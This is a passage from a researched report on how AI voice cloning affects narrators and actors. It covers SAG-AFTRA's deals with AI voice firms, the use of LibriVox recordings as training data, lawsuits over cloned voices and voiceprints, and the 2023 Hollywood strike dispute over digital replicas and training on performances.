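Performers may also consent to a recording and later find it used in a product they did not expect. The voice actor Susan Bennett recorded phrases for a speech-software company in 2005 and says she learned only in 2011, from a colleague, that she had become the voice of Siri, Apple's assistant. Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, sued TikTok in 2021 after videos on the app began using a voice built from recordings she had made for what she understood to be translation work, and they settled the same year. Both women were paid for the original sessions.

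### SAG-AFTRA's agreements with AI companies

SAG-AFTRA has acted on this view by negotiating with companies that build synthetic voices. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox* lists three such agreements, all from 2024.

| Company | What it makes | What a member provides | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica Studios | Voices for video games and other media | A replica of their own voice | Minimum terms, consent, and a right to opt out of continued use in new works |
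| Narrativ | Digital audio advertisements | A replica of their own voice | Approval of every use, and payment for each one |
| Ethovox | A base model for other voice products | Recordings for training | Session fees and a share of revenue for as long as the model is in use |

Narrativ's terms give a performer the most control. SAG-AFTRA told members that a brand must identify its product before the performer decides whether to accept. Ethovox is the only one of the three that pays people mainly for training. According to SAG-AFTRA, the public will not use its model directly, and nobody will be able to identify the contributors in the speech it generates.

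Many voice actors disliked the first of these agreements. SAG-AFTRA announced the Replica deal at the CES technology show in January 2024 and said that affected members had approved it, but according to PC Gamer, a lot of industry veterans felt that nobody had listened to them. AI Business' *SAG-AFTRA Deal with AI Voice Cloners Angers Many Actors* reported that Fran Drescher, then the union's president, called the deal "a great example of AI being done right".

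The union responds that some members will license their voices anyway and should be able to do so on decent terms. SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads* quotes Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, calling Narrativ "a safe option" for those who want one. But a company needs only a few voices. If one actor in fifty agrees, it can still offer a full range of synthetic speakers, and the other forty-nine must compete with them.

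Payment for training is also unlikely to replace wages. Suppose a model earned about $730,000, the total for all AI-narrated titles in the Audio Publishers Association's 2025 figures, and its owner shared a tenth of this among 500 contributors. Each would receive $146 for the year, less than the union minimum for one finished hour of narration. These proportions are invented because Ethovox's are not public. A model that also served call centres and advertisers could earn far more.

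None of the three companies makes audiobooks its main business. The agreements matter to narrators mostly because they show what the union considers fair, which is that performers should know about each use, be able to refuse it, and be paid when it goes ahead. The people who recorded the largest public collections of readings had none of these protections and had not asked for them.

### How volunteers' readings became training data

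Speech researchers need recordings with exact transcripts, which are expensive to make. LibriVox's volunteers had already read thousands of books aloud, and the text of most of them was on Project Gutenberg's site, so the researchers only had to match the recordings to the text.

A team from Johns Hopkins University released LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading books, in 2015. To match the audio to the words, the team ran speech-recognition software over each recording and compared the rough transcript with the book's text. They threw out passages where the reader and the text disagreed, and cut the rest into clips of up to about 35 seconds. They also limited each reader to roughly half an hour or less so that a few volunteers wouldn't dominate the collection.

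| Dataset | Year | Hours of speech | Readers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2015 | About 1,000 | About 2,500 | Recognising speech |
| LJ Speech | 2017 | About 24 | 1 | Producing speech |
| LibriTTS | 2019 | 585 | About 2,450 | Producing speech |
| Libri-Light | 2019 | About 60,000 | Over 7,000 | Learning from speech without transcripts |

LibriSpeech was made for speech recognition, so it leaves out punctuation and has fairly low sound quality. Google researchers went back to the original recordings to make LibriTTS. It keeps the punctuation, splits the clips at the ends of sentences and uses a higher sampling rate, because software that reads aloud has to learn where people pause and must sound pleasant. The programmer Keith Ito built LJ Speech from recordings of one volunteer, Linda Johnson, reading seven non-fiction books. Its 13,100 clips became a standard test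 for text-to-speech, so researchers around the world have built systems that speak in her voice.

Libri-Light is much larger than the synthetic Gutenberg collection, which has 35,000 hours. At $250 per finished hour, narrators would have charged

60,000 × $250 = $15 million

to record that much speech. The volunteers did not lose this sum, since they never expected pay, but it gives an idea of what AI developers received for nothing.

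Copyright law allowed this use of the recordings. LibriVox asks every reader to place their recording in the public domain, and the books were already there, so the researchers needed no permission to copy either the text or the sound. A company may do the same for profit.

LibriVox has never restricted its volunteers' recordings to educational and non-profit use, although a press release from VoiceProductions, a voice-over business, describes them as intended for that (The Auto Channel, 2025). The release also estimates that AI companies are using 30,000 to 40,000 hours of LibriVox audio, which is well below the size of Libri-Light. VoiceProductions argues more convincingly that nobody mentioned AI when most of the volunteers made their recordings. Someone who released a reading of *Emma* in 2007 could foresee that a stranger might sell it on CD, but few would have foreseen that a stranger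 could use it to make their voice read other texts.

### What the volunteers thought

In 2024, a developer making a free game out of Plato's dialogues cloned the voices of five volunteer LibriVox readers for its characters. He used an open-source program that, by his account, needed three samples of about ten seconds each. He then told the readers in a LibriVox forum discussion titled *Plato's Socrates, Librivox readers and AI*, hoping for their blessing and offering credit to anyone who wanted it.

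One of the five was pleased, and wrote that it looked like a project they would have liked to join. Others in the thread were uneasy. One asked whether releasing a recording into the public domain also meant giving up the rights in one's voice "to be used by anyone for any purpose ever". Another worried about clones that read badly or read something the volunteer found offensive, and pointed out that some LibriVox readers also narrate professionally and could lose work if a poor imitation circulated. An administrator replied that under US law "anyone can do anything with our files". The developer released the game and credited only LibriVox.

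The administrator was right about the files, but the volunteer had asked about her voice. Copyright covers a recording but not the speaker's voice, so a reader who gives up copyright does not automatically give up any separate right to control imitations of that voice. The law on this was unsettled in 2024, as several people in the thread realised.

Older discussions show a similar range of opinion. In *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings*, the volunteer Andy Minter compared reading for LibriVox to playing a sport in public. He wrote that if somebody found a way of "turning an honest penny" from his recordings, the thought would keep him warm all day. Another participant suspected that many readers did not understand everything "public domain" allowed. In *Donation taken from Librivox and sold on Apple Books!*, a volunteer was angry to find a company selling donated recordings under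 an invented narrator's name, though he didn't mind people using the audio on YouTube. An administrator replied that the matter was "old news."

These are only a few posts, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. But they suggest that volunteers care about the difference between reuse in general and reuse that misrepresents who is speaking, a distinction that a public-domain release does not make.

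### The voice in the Gutenberg collection

Walsh and colleagues don't identify the training data or the person behind the collection's neutral voice, but their references give some idea of the technology. They cite AdaSpeech 4, a Microsoft system, for the demonstration that read books in a visitor's own voice. Microsoft's researchers had trained the original AdaSpeech on LibriTTS and tested an earlier system, FastSpeech, on Linda Johnson's recordings, so the research the project drew on had used LibriVox volunteers' speech for years.

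Microsoft probably made the neutral voice by paying an actor to record many hours in a studio, rather than by using volunteers' recordings. Companies usually make stock voices this way because they need consistent sound and a clear right to sell the result. The actor's contract may or may not have mentioned audiobooks, and the voice may be built on a separate base model trained on other people's speech.

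Microsoft's disclosures don't settle that last point. Loevy & Loevy's *Microsoft BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by narrators and journalists, alleges that the company has never published a full account of the recordings behind its commercial voices. Microsoft has disclosed more about its research models. It trained VALL-E on Libri-Light and reported about 200,000 hours of training data for NaturalSpeech 3. The complaint gives only one side's account, but Microsoft could easily refute this allegation by pointing to a published list of the recordings.

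Anyone who thinks consent is what matters therefore cannot yet judge the Gutenberg recordings. On this view, the project wronged no performer if an actor agreed to the use and the base model drew on licensed or public-domain speech. If the base model used narrators' commercial audiobooks without permission, releasing the recordings for free does not make that any better.

### Apple and the Findaway clause

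A similar dispute had arisen a few months before the Gutenberg release. Findaway Voices, a Spotify-owned company, distributed audiobooks to dozens of shops for independent authors and narrators. A clause in its agreement allowed Apple to use the audiobook files for machine learning. In February 2023 Wired reported that narrators had only recently noticed the clause and that several felt betrayed. Apple had begun selling AI-narrated audiobooks the month before.

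The narrators' main objection was that Apple could use their performances to build a product that would replace them. They also questioned who had given permission. The audiobook's owner, often the author, usually signs the distribution agreement, and a narrator who took a flat fee might never see it. Apple could therefore have a valid licence for the recording from someone who could not consent on the narrator's behalf.

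A contract clause is a weak form of consent even when the narrator signs it. An author or narrator who needs to reach Apple's customers has little power to strike one sentence from a distributor's standard terms, and may not read it. The union's agreement with Narrativ avoids this problem by having performers approve each advertisement, which takes more time but leaves no doubt about what they accepted.

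Spotify paused the arrangement after the objections. SAG-AFTRA told its members that Apple and Findaway had agreed to stop using their files for machine learning. It never became clear whether Apple had already trained a model on any of them, or what would happen to such a model. The film studios' wish to train AI on actors' performances became an issue in the actors' strike that July.

### Suing over a voice

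In June 2023, with Hollywood's writers already on strike, the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were listening to a podcast about AI and the entertainment industry when a chatbot answered questions in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They traced it to Lovo, a Californian company that sold synthetic voices. Both had recorded scripts some years earlier for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients assured them that the recordings were for research or for testing radio scripts, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

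The actors sued Lovo in 2024. On 10 July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025), he let the contract claims proceed because the Fiverr messages supported the allegation that Lovo had gone beyond what the actors agreed to. He also allowed claims under New York's privacy and consumer-protection laws and a copyright claim over Sage's original recording, but dismissed several other copyright and trademark claims. The actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025), presented the ruling as a series of victories, but it was a preliminary ruling, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true.

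Judge Oetken also let them rewrite a claim that training the software on their recordings had infringed copyright. That claim would have mattered most to other narrators, because it did not depend on an audible imitation. Lovo again asked him to dismiss it, and a hearing was set for 16 June 2026. On 27 May the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what a business owns and pays its creditors (*Notice of Bankruptcy*, 2026). Oetken halted the case the next day.

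Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure evidently leaves out anything the actors might win. Even if the trustee paid them everything that remained, about $227,000 before costs, they would have to share it with the class of performers on whose behalf they sued.

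The audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, joined by an author and publishers, sued ElevenLabs in a Delaware federal court in August 2024. They alleged that the company had bypassed copy protection to copy their audiobooks, and that two of its standard voices, "Bella" and "Adam", imitated the two narrators. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, so the court did not rule on whether a company may train AI on commercial audiobooks.

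### A voice is not a recording

David Greene, a former host on the US network National Public Radio, sued Google in January 2026. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with synthetic hosts, and Greene says the default male host copies his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google says the voice belongs to a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. The summary also cites a forensic analysis that found, with 53 to 60 per cent confidence, that Google had trained the voice on Greene's recordings. If those figures are read as probabilities, they are weak evidence of copying.

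Greene may not need to prove copying. Google had moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed, and on 23 July 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) sent the case back to state court. He reasoned that Greene's claims concerned the system's output, a voice that sounded like Greene's, and not the recordings that went into it. He relied on a 1988 decision for the singer Bette Midler. An advertising agency had licensed one of her songs and hired a backing singer to imitate her, and the court held that copyright cannot cover a voice.

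The comparison with Midler weakens Google's defence, because even if the company did pay an actor, a court could still find against it for deliberately choosing one who sounded like Greene. However, Breyer decided only which court should hear the case. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a California judge rejected Google's argument that Greene had no valid legal claim even if his account of events was true, so Greene must now prove that account.

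Breyer's reasoning also helps with the volunteer's question on the LibriVox forum. If copyright does not cover a voice, then releasing a recording from copyright does not settle who may imitate the reader. A volunteer would still struggle to win a case, because such claims usually depend on the commercial value of a recognisable voice, and few LibriVox readers are famous.

A Tokyo court reached a similar view of voices on 30 September 2026. Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese voice actor with a well-known baritone, complained about more than 180 TikTok videos narrated in a voice like his. The defence said the voice was AI-generated and merely resembled Tsuda's. The court held that exploiting the commercial appeal of his voice without permission infringed his publicity rights, according to the Associated Press report *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi,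 2026). It refused his demand to have the videos deleted only because the account had already closed.

### The Illinois cases

Most narrators in a training set could not point to a voice that sounded like theirs, as Greene and Tsuda could. In May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and narrators filed nine lawsuits that try to avoid this problem by challenging the training itself. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) lists the defendants as Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Two of the plaintiffs narrate audiobooks. Lindsey Dorcus has recorded more than 200, and Victoria Nassif specialises in Arabic-accented readings of Arab American authors.

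The plaintiffs rely chiefly on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a person's voiceprint, a mathematical description of a voice that can identify the speaker. They argue that training extracts a voiceprint from every recording and stores it in the model. In their complaint against Microsoft, they point out that the company tells business customers to get explicit written permission before cloning anyone's voice, and they argue that it ignored consent when gathering its own training data.

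The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs say Microsoft broke five separate provisions and want damages for each, or $5,000 to $25,000 per person. For a hypothetical class of 1,000 speakers, the total would be $5 million to $25 million. They also ask the court to make Microsoft destroy or retrain the models. Such an order would not erase the Gutenberg audiobooks, because they are finished recordings that people have already downloaded.

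One serious difficulty for the plaintiffs is showing that the companies used their recordings at all. So far they argue from circumstance, saying that their recordings are ideal for training because they are long, clean, easily available and read by a single speaker. The one large audiobook dataset that Microsoft has disclosed contains volunteers' readings, not commercial ones. Apple's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026).

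They must also persuade a judge that a model contains voiceprints in the legal sense. A model trained on thousands of people may keep only general patterns of speech and nothing that would identify Dorcus. The plaintiffs answer that Microsoft's papers describe components that capture a speaker's timbre and can reproduce a stranger's voice from three seconds of audio. That proves the software can describe a voice it is given, but the cases will probably be decided on whether it retains a description of each voice it was trained on.

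At the end of July, Google and Meta asked the judges to throw out the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple wanted a single judge to hear them all. Meisel mentions only one earlier voiceprint settlement under the Illinois law, and it was small. Whole Foods, which had used voiceprints specifically to identify its warehouse workers, paid $300,000 over 330 of them, about $900 each before legal fees.

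### Narrators who license their own voices

Narrators who make replicas of their own voices for Audible choose which books the replicas may read and receive a share of the royalties. A narrator might accept because a replica could earn her more per hour of her own work. If a seven-hour book takes her seventeen and a half hours of work, the union minimum comes to about $100 per hour worked. If a replica earned her only $400 in royalties but needed three hours of checking, she would make about $133 per hour worked and have time to take on other books.

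Other narrators would have read some of the books that a popular narrator's replica reads. Her working hours no longer limit how many books her voice can record, so the same system that protects her can concentrate work in fewer hands. Translation extends this effect to other languages. Audible told Publishers Weekly in May 2025 that it planned to carry narrators' own voices from English into Spanish, French, Italian and German. An American narrator may be happy to consent to a Spanish edition that a narrator in Madrid might otherwise have been hired to read.

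Storytel licensed the voice of Stefan Sauk, a popular Swedish actor and narrator, for the feature that lets subscribers switch narrators. A person has already recorded each of those books, so the clone doesn't replace the original narrator. But listeners do learn that Sauk's voice can be used for any book, which could affect how Storytel produces the next one. Bolinda took the most cautious approach of these projects, using its clone of Barbara Cartland's voice only to open and close the audiobooks. It is also the only project where the person imitated could not agree to it, so her estate decided for her.

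### Michael Caine reads Homer

Michael Caine licensed his voice to ElevenLabs in 2025, saying the aim was to amplify voices, not replace them. The company's reading app uses his voice for its 2026 *Odyssey*. ElevenLabs had to pay for Caine's voice, but the poem is in the public domain, as are many English translations.

If consent and payment are all that matter, Caine's licensing of his voice is in order, but the base model underneath his clone is disputed. In Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), one of the nine Illinois suits, narrators allege that ElevenLabs trained its software on their voices without asking. A single audiobook can therefore combine a public-domain text, a famous voice under licence and a disputed contribution from people listeners won't be able to identify.

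Caine earns money from narration he did not have to record. By the ratio Project Gutenberg's Greg Newby gave for human reading, a thirteen-hour recording would take roughly 28 to 37 hours at the microphone, a lot to ask of a retired 93-year-old. ElevenLabs gains publicity for its app, and listeners get a voice they like. Before cloning, a producer who couldn't get Caine would have had to hire someone else.

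The effect on that somebody else shows up in the sum that sets the most a publisher can afford to pay a narrator: the cost of the synthetic reading per finished hour, plus any extra income from the human one. Suppose that the software costs $20 per finished hour and a licence for a star's voice adds $100. Suppose also that his name sells 300 more copies than an unknown narrator would, at $5 each. The human reading now brings in $1,500 less, and the limit becomes

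$120 − $1,500 / 13 ≈ $5 per finished hour

No professional could work for that. Even if the famous name sold no extra copies, the limit on a narrator's fee would be $120, less than half the union minimum. A celebrity who read in person used to cost far more than an ordinary narrator, so ordinary narrators got most of the books. A cloned celebrity voice can be cheap enough to compete for those books too.

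ElevenLabs probably never intended to hire anyone for the *Odyssey*, so this recording may not have taken a commission from any narrator. The larger risk is to beginners who get their first jobs from self-publishing authors. Weber reports that those authors can choose from a catalogue of ElevenLabs voices that includes clones of actors such as Caine, although his representatives may want to approve each book and a high fee would put off most authors.

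## What studios and actors argued over in the 2023 strike

Hollywood's actors also made consent their main demand on AI, but they were bargaining over screen acting. SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP were negotiating a replacement for their 2020 contract for film, television and streaming work. By 5 June 2023, nearly 98 per cent of the members who voted had authorised a strike, SAG-AFTRA reported in its summer magazine. The talks broke down on 12 July.

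Most of the disputed items concerned pay, benefits and auditions rather than AI. The union wanted a general wage rise of 11 per cent in the first year and 4 per cent in each of the next two, and the studios offered 5, 4 and 3.5 per cent. Compounded, that is about 20 per cent against 13, and the union put inflation since the 2020 contract at over 18 per cent. It also asked for a share of streaming revenue because residuals, the payments performers receive for later showings of their work, had shrunk as viewers moved to streaming. The studios refused. The caps on what employers pay into the pension and health funds had not changed for forty years, and the union wanted them raised. It also wanted limits on self-taped auditions, which actors film at their own expense. When the studios suspended a later round of talks on 11 October, they gave money as the main reason. AMPTP (2023) said that the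 union's streaming proposal would cost more than $800 million a year. SAG-AFTRA replied that this overstated the cost by 60 per cent, implying a figure of about $500 million.

### One day's pay for a scan

The loudest argument about AI concerned background actors, the extras in crowds and street scenes. According to the trade newspaper Variety, about 32,000 of the 160,000 members on strike had worked as background actors at least once in the previous year, and at $187 a day they were the union's lowest-paid members. On 13 July the AMPTP described its AI offer as "groundbreaking". Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, replied at a press conference that the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day, own the scan and use it "for the rest of eternity" in any production, without asking the actors or paying them again.

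Four days later the union gave a different figure. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) has the studios offering to pay for half a day's labour. At $187 a day the two versions differ by $93.50, which matters little compared with the claim about perpetual use. But the discrepancy is a reminder that the union was paraphrasing. Its negotiating committee wrote the whole dispute as a dialogue between "Us" and "Them", and "Them" begins an offer on hair and make-up with "Begrudgingly", a word no studio negotiator would have used there. News outlets widely repeated the lines about scanning, though Fortune (2023) called them the union's "characterization" of the studios' position.

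Many extras found the charge believable because studios had already scanned them. Prince Royal, a Los Angeles actor, told Variety that while working on *The Flash* he had to stand with his arms raised in a trailer fitted with hundreds of cameras. He said the crew told the extras that the scans were for continuity and special effects, and that anyone who refused would go home without pay. Another background actor, Rubalcaba, said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2023) that she had never agreed to let her digital replica appear in the background of a scene, and she might never find out if a studio used it. "Digital replica" is the contract term for a digital copy of a particular performer's voice or likeness.

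These accounts show that extras often did not know what would happen to their scans. They do not show that any studio reused a scan in another production, and neither actor said one had.

### The studios' denial

The AMPTP called the union's account false the same day in its *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023). It said the current proposal would let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film that employed the actor. Any other use would require the actor's consent and separate bargaining, with a minimum payment.

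On 18 July the AMPTP went further, saying a studio would need a performer's written consent to create a replica and would have to describe its intended use in the film. For any later use, the studio would need consent to that specific use and would have to pay for it. The AMPTP said it had explicitly told the union that the rule on later use covered background actors as well as principal actors, who have named or speaking parts.

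The AMPTP also said producers would still have to hire up to a specified number of union background actors per day, as an existing rule requires. The rule would limit job losses without preventing them. If the required number were 25 and a scene needed 100 people, replicas could not displace the first 25 but could displace the other 75.

In the last public exchange of that month, the union and the AMPTP disputed the chart of proposals and counter-offers that the union had released with its statement on 17 July. On 21 July the AMPTP called substantial portions of the chart misleading and published its own version, which added the producers' comments to the union's text. The AMPTP said it had accepted the union's demand for "informed consent" on AI. The union told the trade site Deadline that it stood "unequivocally" by everything it had said, according to *AMPTP disputes SAG-AFTRA’s “misleading”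 claims about last contract offer*.

| Point in dispute | Union's account of the studios' offer | Studios' account |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for scanning a background actor | One day's pay, or half a day's | No figure in the statements of 13 and 18 July |
| Using the replica in the same film | Allowed, as part of "any purpose" | Allowed, with written consent |
| Using it in other productions | Allowed for ever, without consent or pay | Only with specific consent and payment |
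| Changing a principal actor's dialogue or creating new scenes | Allowed without informed consent | Consent needed, apart from traditional editing and post-production |
| Training AI on performances | Allowed without consent or pay | No answer |

### At hiring or at each use

Variety's reporting largely reconciles the two seemingly incompatible accounts of background scanning. The studios had proposed that a background actor's consent "may be obtained at the time of employment". A studio could then put a release in the hiring paperwork and truthfully say it had the actor's consent. Crabtree-Ireland told members on 18 July that a standard sentence deep inside a contract was "fictional consent". The union wanted actors to bargain separately once a studio had a particular use in mind, because only then would they know what they were agreeing to.

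The AMPTP said it had verbally accepted this on 12 July, the last day of talks. In its *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), dated 17 July, it complained that the union's account left out that day's verbal offers. The union may therefore have been describing the written proposal while the studios described the amended one. The union had some reason to rely on the written version, since a verbal offer is hard to enforce until it is written down.

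Timing does not explain the disagreement about money. The union said the studios offered no compensation for later use, but the studios said they offered a minimum payment. Either the payment was another of the studios' concessions on 12 July, or one side was wrong. Both sides published only summaries of the AI proposal, so outsiders could not check their claims. Most likely, the union overstated the offer that stood on 13 July but accurately described what a studio could do if an actor signed everything away on the first day.

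Extras were already signing very broad releases. Variety quoted the voucher that Central Casting, a large agency for extras, gives them with their pay stubs. In small print on the back, the actor grants the production company all rights to the results of the day's work "throughout the universe in perpetuity". Most people ignored the wording because producers rarely moved extras' performances into other projects. Ron Ostrow, a background actor on the negotiating committee, said the union had treated it as meaningless until AI gave it "a whole new meaning". Central Casting replied that the union had reviewed the voucher many times without objecting and that the wording came from the union's own contract.

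That contract also protected principal actors better than background actors. A producer had to bargain with a principal actor before reusing their footage in a separate production. Background actors did not count as "performers" under that clause, so it did not cover them. The union was partly trying to close this gap, which it had accepted for years when reusing a background actor's image was rarely worth the trouble.

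An actor's bargaining power depends heavily on when the studio asks for consent. An extra who refuses at hiring can lose the day's work and its $187 wage, while one who refuses a later use of the replica has already been paid for the day and loses only the fee for that use. Being asked later also lets the actor seek more money if the new role is large. The studios had practical reasons to prefer getting consent once, at hiring, since they often finish crowd scenes months after filming, when hundreds of extras may be hard to trace. They had long copied small groups of extras to fill stadiums, a technique called tiling, and some on their side warned that the union's demands would outlaw standard visual-effects work.

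After the strike, Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board who voted against the deal, raised the same objection. He said that consent at hiring "isn't consent" but "coercion", because an actor who wants the job has to agree, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). Crabtree-Ireland, who had made much the same argument against the studios in July, was now defending the contract. He told a panel at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, that no strike could have stopped AI "no matter how long", and that staying out longer would not have increased the union's leverage. Eighty-six per cent of the national board had approved the deal.

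### More days in the same film

The studios' denial also did not address how replicas could reduce an actor's paid days on a single film. On 13 July they said a company could use a background actor's replica in the film that employed the actor, and they mentioned a minimum payment only for other uses. Suppose a film needs the same background actor for ten days at $187 a day. If the studio scans her on the first day and uses the replica for the other nine, she earns $187 instead of $1,870, even though the studio has kept its promise not to use the scan elsewhere.

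The union's claim that studios wanted to use scans of extras for eternity drew attention away from the arguably more immediate possibility that they would use the scans to fill out the film they were already making. Studios have an obvious reason to do that, while reusing a particular extra's face in another film years later brings little benefit over hiring a new extra or generating a face that belongs to nobody. Rick Markman, a background actor who had always refused to be scanned, asked Variety why a studio that could manipulate his image "any way they want" would ever hire him again.

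Royal worried about his career as well as his wages. He saw background work as a way into acting and feared that a studio would already hold his image if he became well known. He wrote to the union's leaders asking them to make the studios delete all existing scans. Rules about future consent could not fully address his concern because his scan predated them.

### Training on performances

In its written statement of 17 July, the union also accused the studios of wanting to use performers' "images, likenesses, and performances" to train new generative AI systems without consent or compensation. This charge got less attention than the one about extras. Such training might produce a synthetic performer, a digital character who is not a copy of any particular person. This part of the Hollywood dispute was the closest to the narrators' complaint about Apple and Findaway earlier that year, since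 in both cases the employer or distributor could have used recordings of performances to build a product that didn't look or sound like any particular person.

The studios did not respond on AI training. Their statement of 13 July dealt only with replicas of background actors. On 18 July they covered replicas and alterations of a performance, and the AI row of their chart again covered consent to these but not training. The terms they published on 11 October were almost the same as July's and also left out training.

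Their silence does not prove the charge, but later events support its substance. The union and the Writers Guild of America, which had gone on strike in May, both sought a blanket restriction on training and neither got one, according to Variety's *Jennifer Aniston's Eyes and Brad Pitt's Smile*. The writers settled for an agreement to disagree, which left them free to fight the issue in court or in the next negotiations. In 2025 Crabtree-Ireland said that a new contract for commercials contained the first limit on AI training that SAG-AFTRA had won, according to No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future*. If the film studios had been willing to accept a limit in July 2023, the union would presumably have taken it.

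The union's wording went slightly beyond the evidence. It described studios demanding a right to train AI, when they may only have refused to give one up. The practical difference is small, because a studio usually owns the copyright in its films and would not need an actor's permission under copyright law to copy them. An actor in a 1995 film had therefore lost control of the recording long before anybody thought of using it as training data, much like a narrator whose publisher owns her audiobooks. In its magazine, the union called the combination of studios' copyright ownership and AI technology a "colossal" threat.

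Crabtree-Ireland took the argument to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, at a discussion of AI and the creative industries on 4 October. In *Acting union calls out Hollywood studios for 'double standard' on AI use* (2023), the technology site The Register reported that he wanted studios to obtain explicit consent, give credit and pay fairly before training on an actor's likeness. He called it a "double standard" that a studio would sue an actor who used its intellectual property without permission, yet saw no wrong in using the actor's work that way. The comparison is persuasive but legally weak, since the studio owns the film and the actor generally does not. His point is also that performers need a contract, because copyright alone gives them little protection here.

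### A whole cinematic universe

In July the union said that the studios wanted to use people's likenesses for any purpose without consent. When the talks collapsed on 11 October, the AMPTP repeated that a studio could not reuse a replica unless the performer specifically consented to the new use and was paid for it. The union now accepted that the proposal included a consent step but objected to how much one signature could cover. It told members that the companies were still demanding "consent" on the first day of employment for an entire cinematic universe, or any franchise.

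Both October accounts could be accurate if the studios counted a franchise as a specific use. An actor in a superhero film might then agree on the first day to appear as a replica in every later film of the series, including unwritten ones. The union wanted to limit each consent to one project. In Variety's example, Harrison Ford could agree to AI in one *Indiana Jones* film, but his contract could not let the studio replicate him in later ones. The final agreement allowed one consent to cover several projects if the contract named them.

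### The "last, best and final" offer

AI was the main issue in the last ten days of the strike. The studios sent a new AI proposal on 31 October, and on 1 November union negotiators spent more than three hours presenting their reply, according to SAG-AFTRA. On 4 November the AMPTP submitted what it called its "last, best and final" offer. Two days later the union told members that the sides still had no agreement on "several essential items", including AI. Neither side released the details, as ABC7 noted, so most of what is known about the final AI dispute comes from anonymous sources quoted in the press.

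The union's side told The Hollywood Reporter that the studios wanted to pay Schedule F performers once for a scan and nothing for using or reusing it, according to Engadget's *Hollywood studios reportedly want to recycle dead actors’ AI likenesses*. Schedule F is a contract category for performers earning more than $32,000 per television episode or $60,000 per film. The union says it was meant for stars, who can bargain for themselves and give up payments such as weekly overtime. But its thresholds had not risen for decades, and by July the union was complaining that some actors on Schedule F earned less than colleagues on a lower schedule. The clause would therefore have affected working actors as well as famous ones.

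A source on the studios' side gave Fortune a different account. Confino (2023) reported in *Hollywood is fighting over the ‘Zombie Clause’* that, according to this source, studios would pay a performer for the scan based on an estimate of the work the performer would otherwise have done, and would need consent for any other project, including sequels. Both sources agreed that the studio would pay at the start, and the union's source conceded that living performers would have to consent. They still disagreed on whether a performer would be paid again. For example, if a studio scanned an actor for one $60,000 film and used the replica in two others at the same rate, up to $120,000 of that actor's pay would be in dispute.

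The clause on dead performers attracted more attention, and critics on social media called it the Zombie Clause. The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted by Gizmodo, said the studios would have gained the right to use scans of deceased performers without the consent of their estates or the union. A union source told the paper that the wording "behooves them to have you dead". Confino's source denied this and said a producer would need consent from the estate, the performer's representatives or "who owns their rights as determined by law".

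The last phrase may explain how both sources could believe what they said. Variety reported that California gave estates control over a dead actor's name and likeness for 70 years, but only in commercial endorsements, not in films or television programmes. A studio could in theory have made a new western with a digital John Wayne without asking anyone. A clause requiring consent from whoever held the legal rights could therefore have sounded protective while requiring nothing for a film. This is only a possible reading, since it rests on a phrase an anonymous source used when speaking to a reporter.

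The sides settled their dispute over dead actors' likenesses within days. Variety reported by 8 November that they had reached a common understanding, and the strike ended just after midnight. Crabtree-Ireland later said that the power to use dead actors without permission "is gone" and that studios would "have to go to the estate". He helped negotiate the deal and wanted members to approve it, but his words suggest that the studios' offer had included some version of the clause.

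The union also feared that a studio could build a synthetic performer out of recognisable features of several real actors, and this too was among the last points the sides settled. The union's demand was strongest in cases like Crabtree-Ireland's example of a character with Brad Pitt's smile and Jennifer Aniston's eyes, because an audience could see whose features they were. The demand offered little to actors whose performances were used in training but left nothing a viewer could recognise.

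### Audiobooks and audio description

The negotiations did not cover audiobooks, which fall under other contracts, so no studio concession on replicas would have changed narrators' terms. SAG-AFTRA listed audiobooks among the work that members could accept during the strike, along with dubbing, television animation, video games and commercials.

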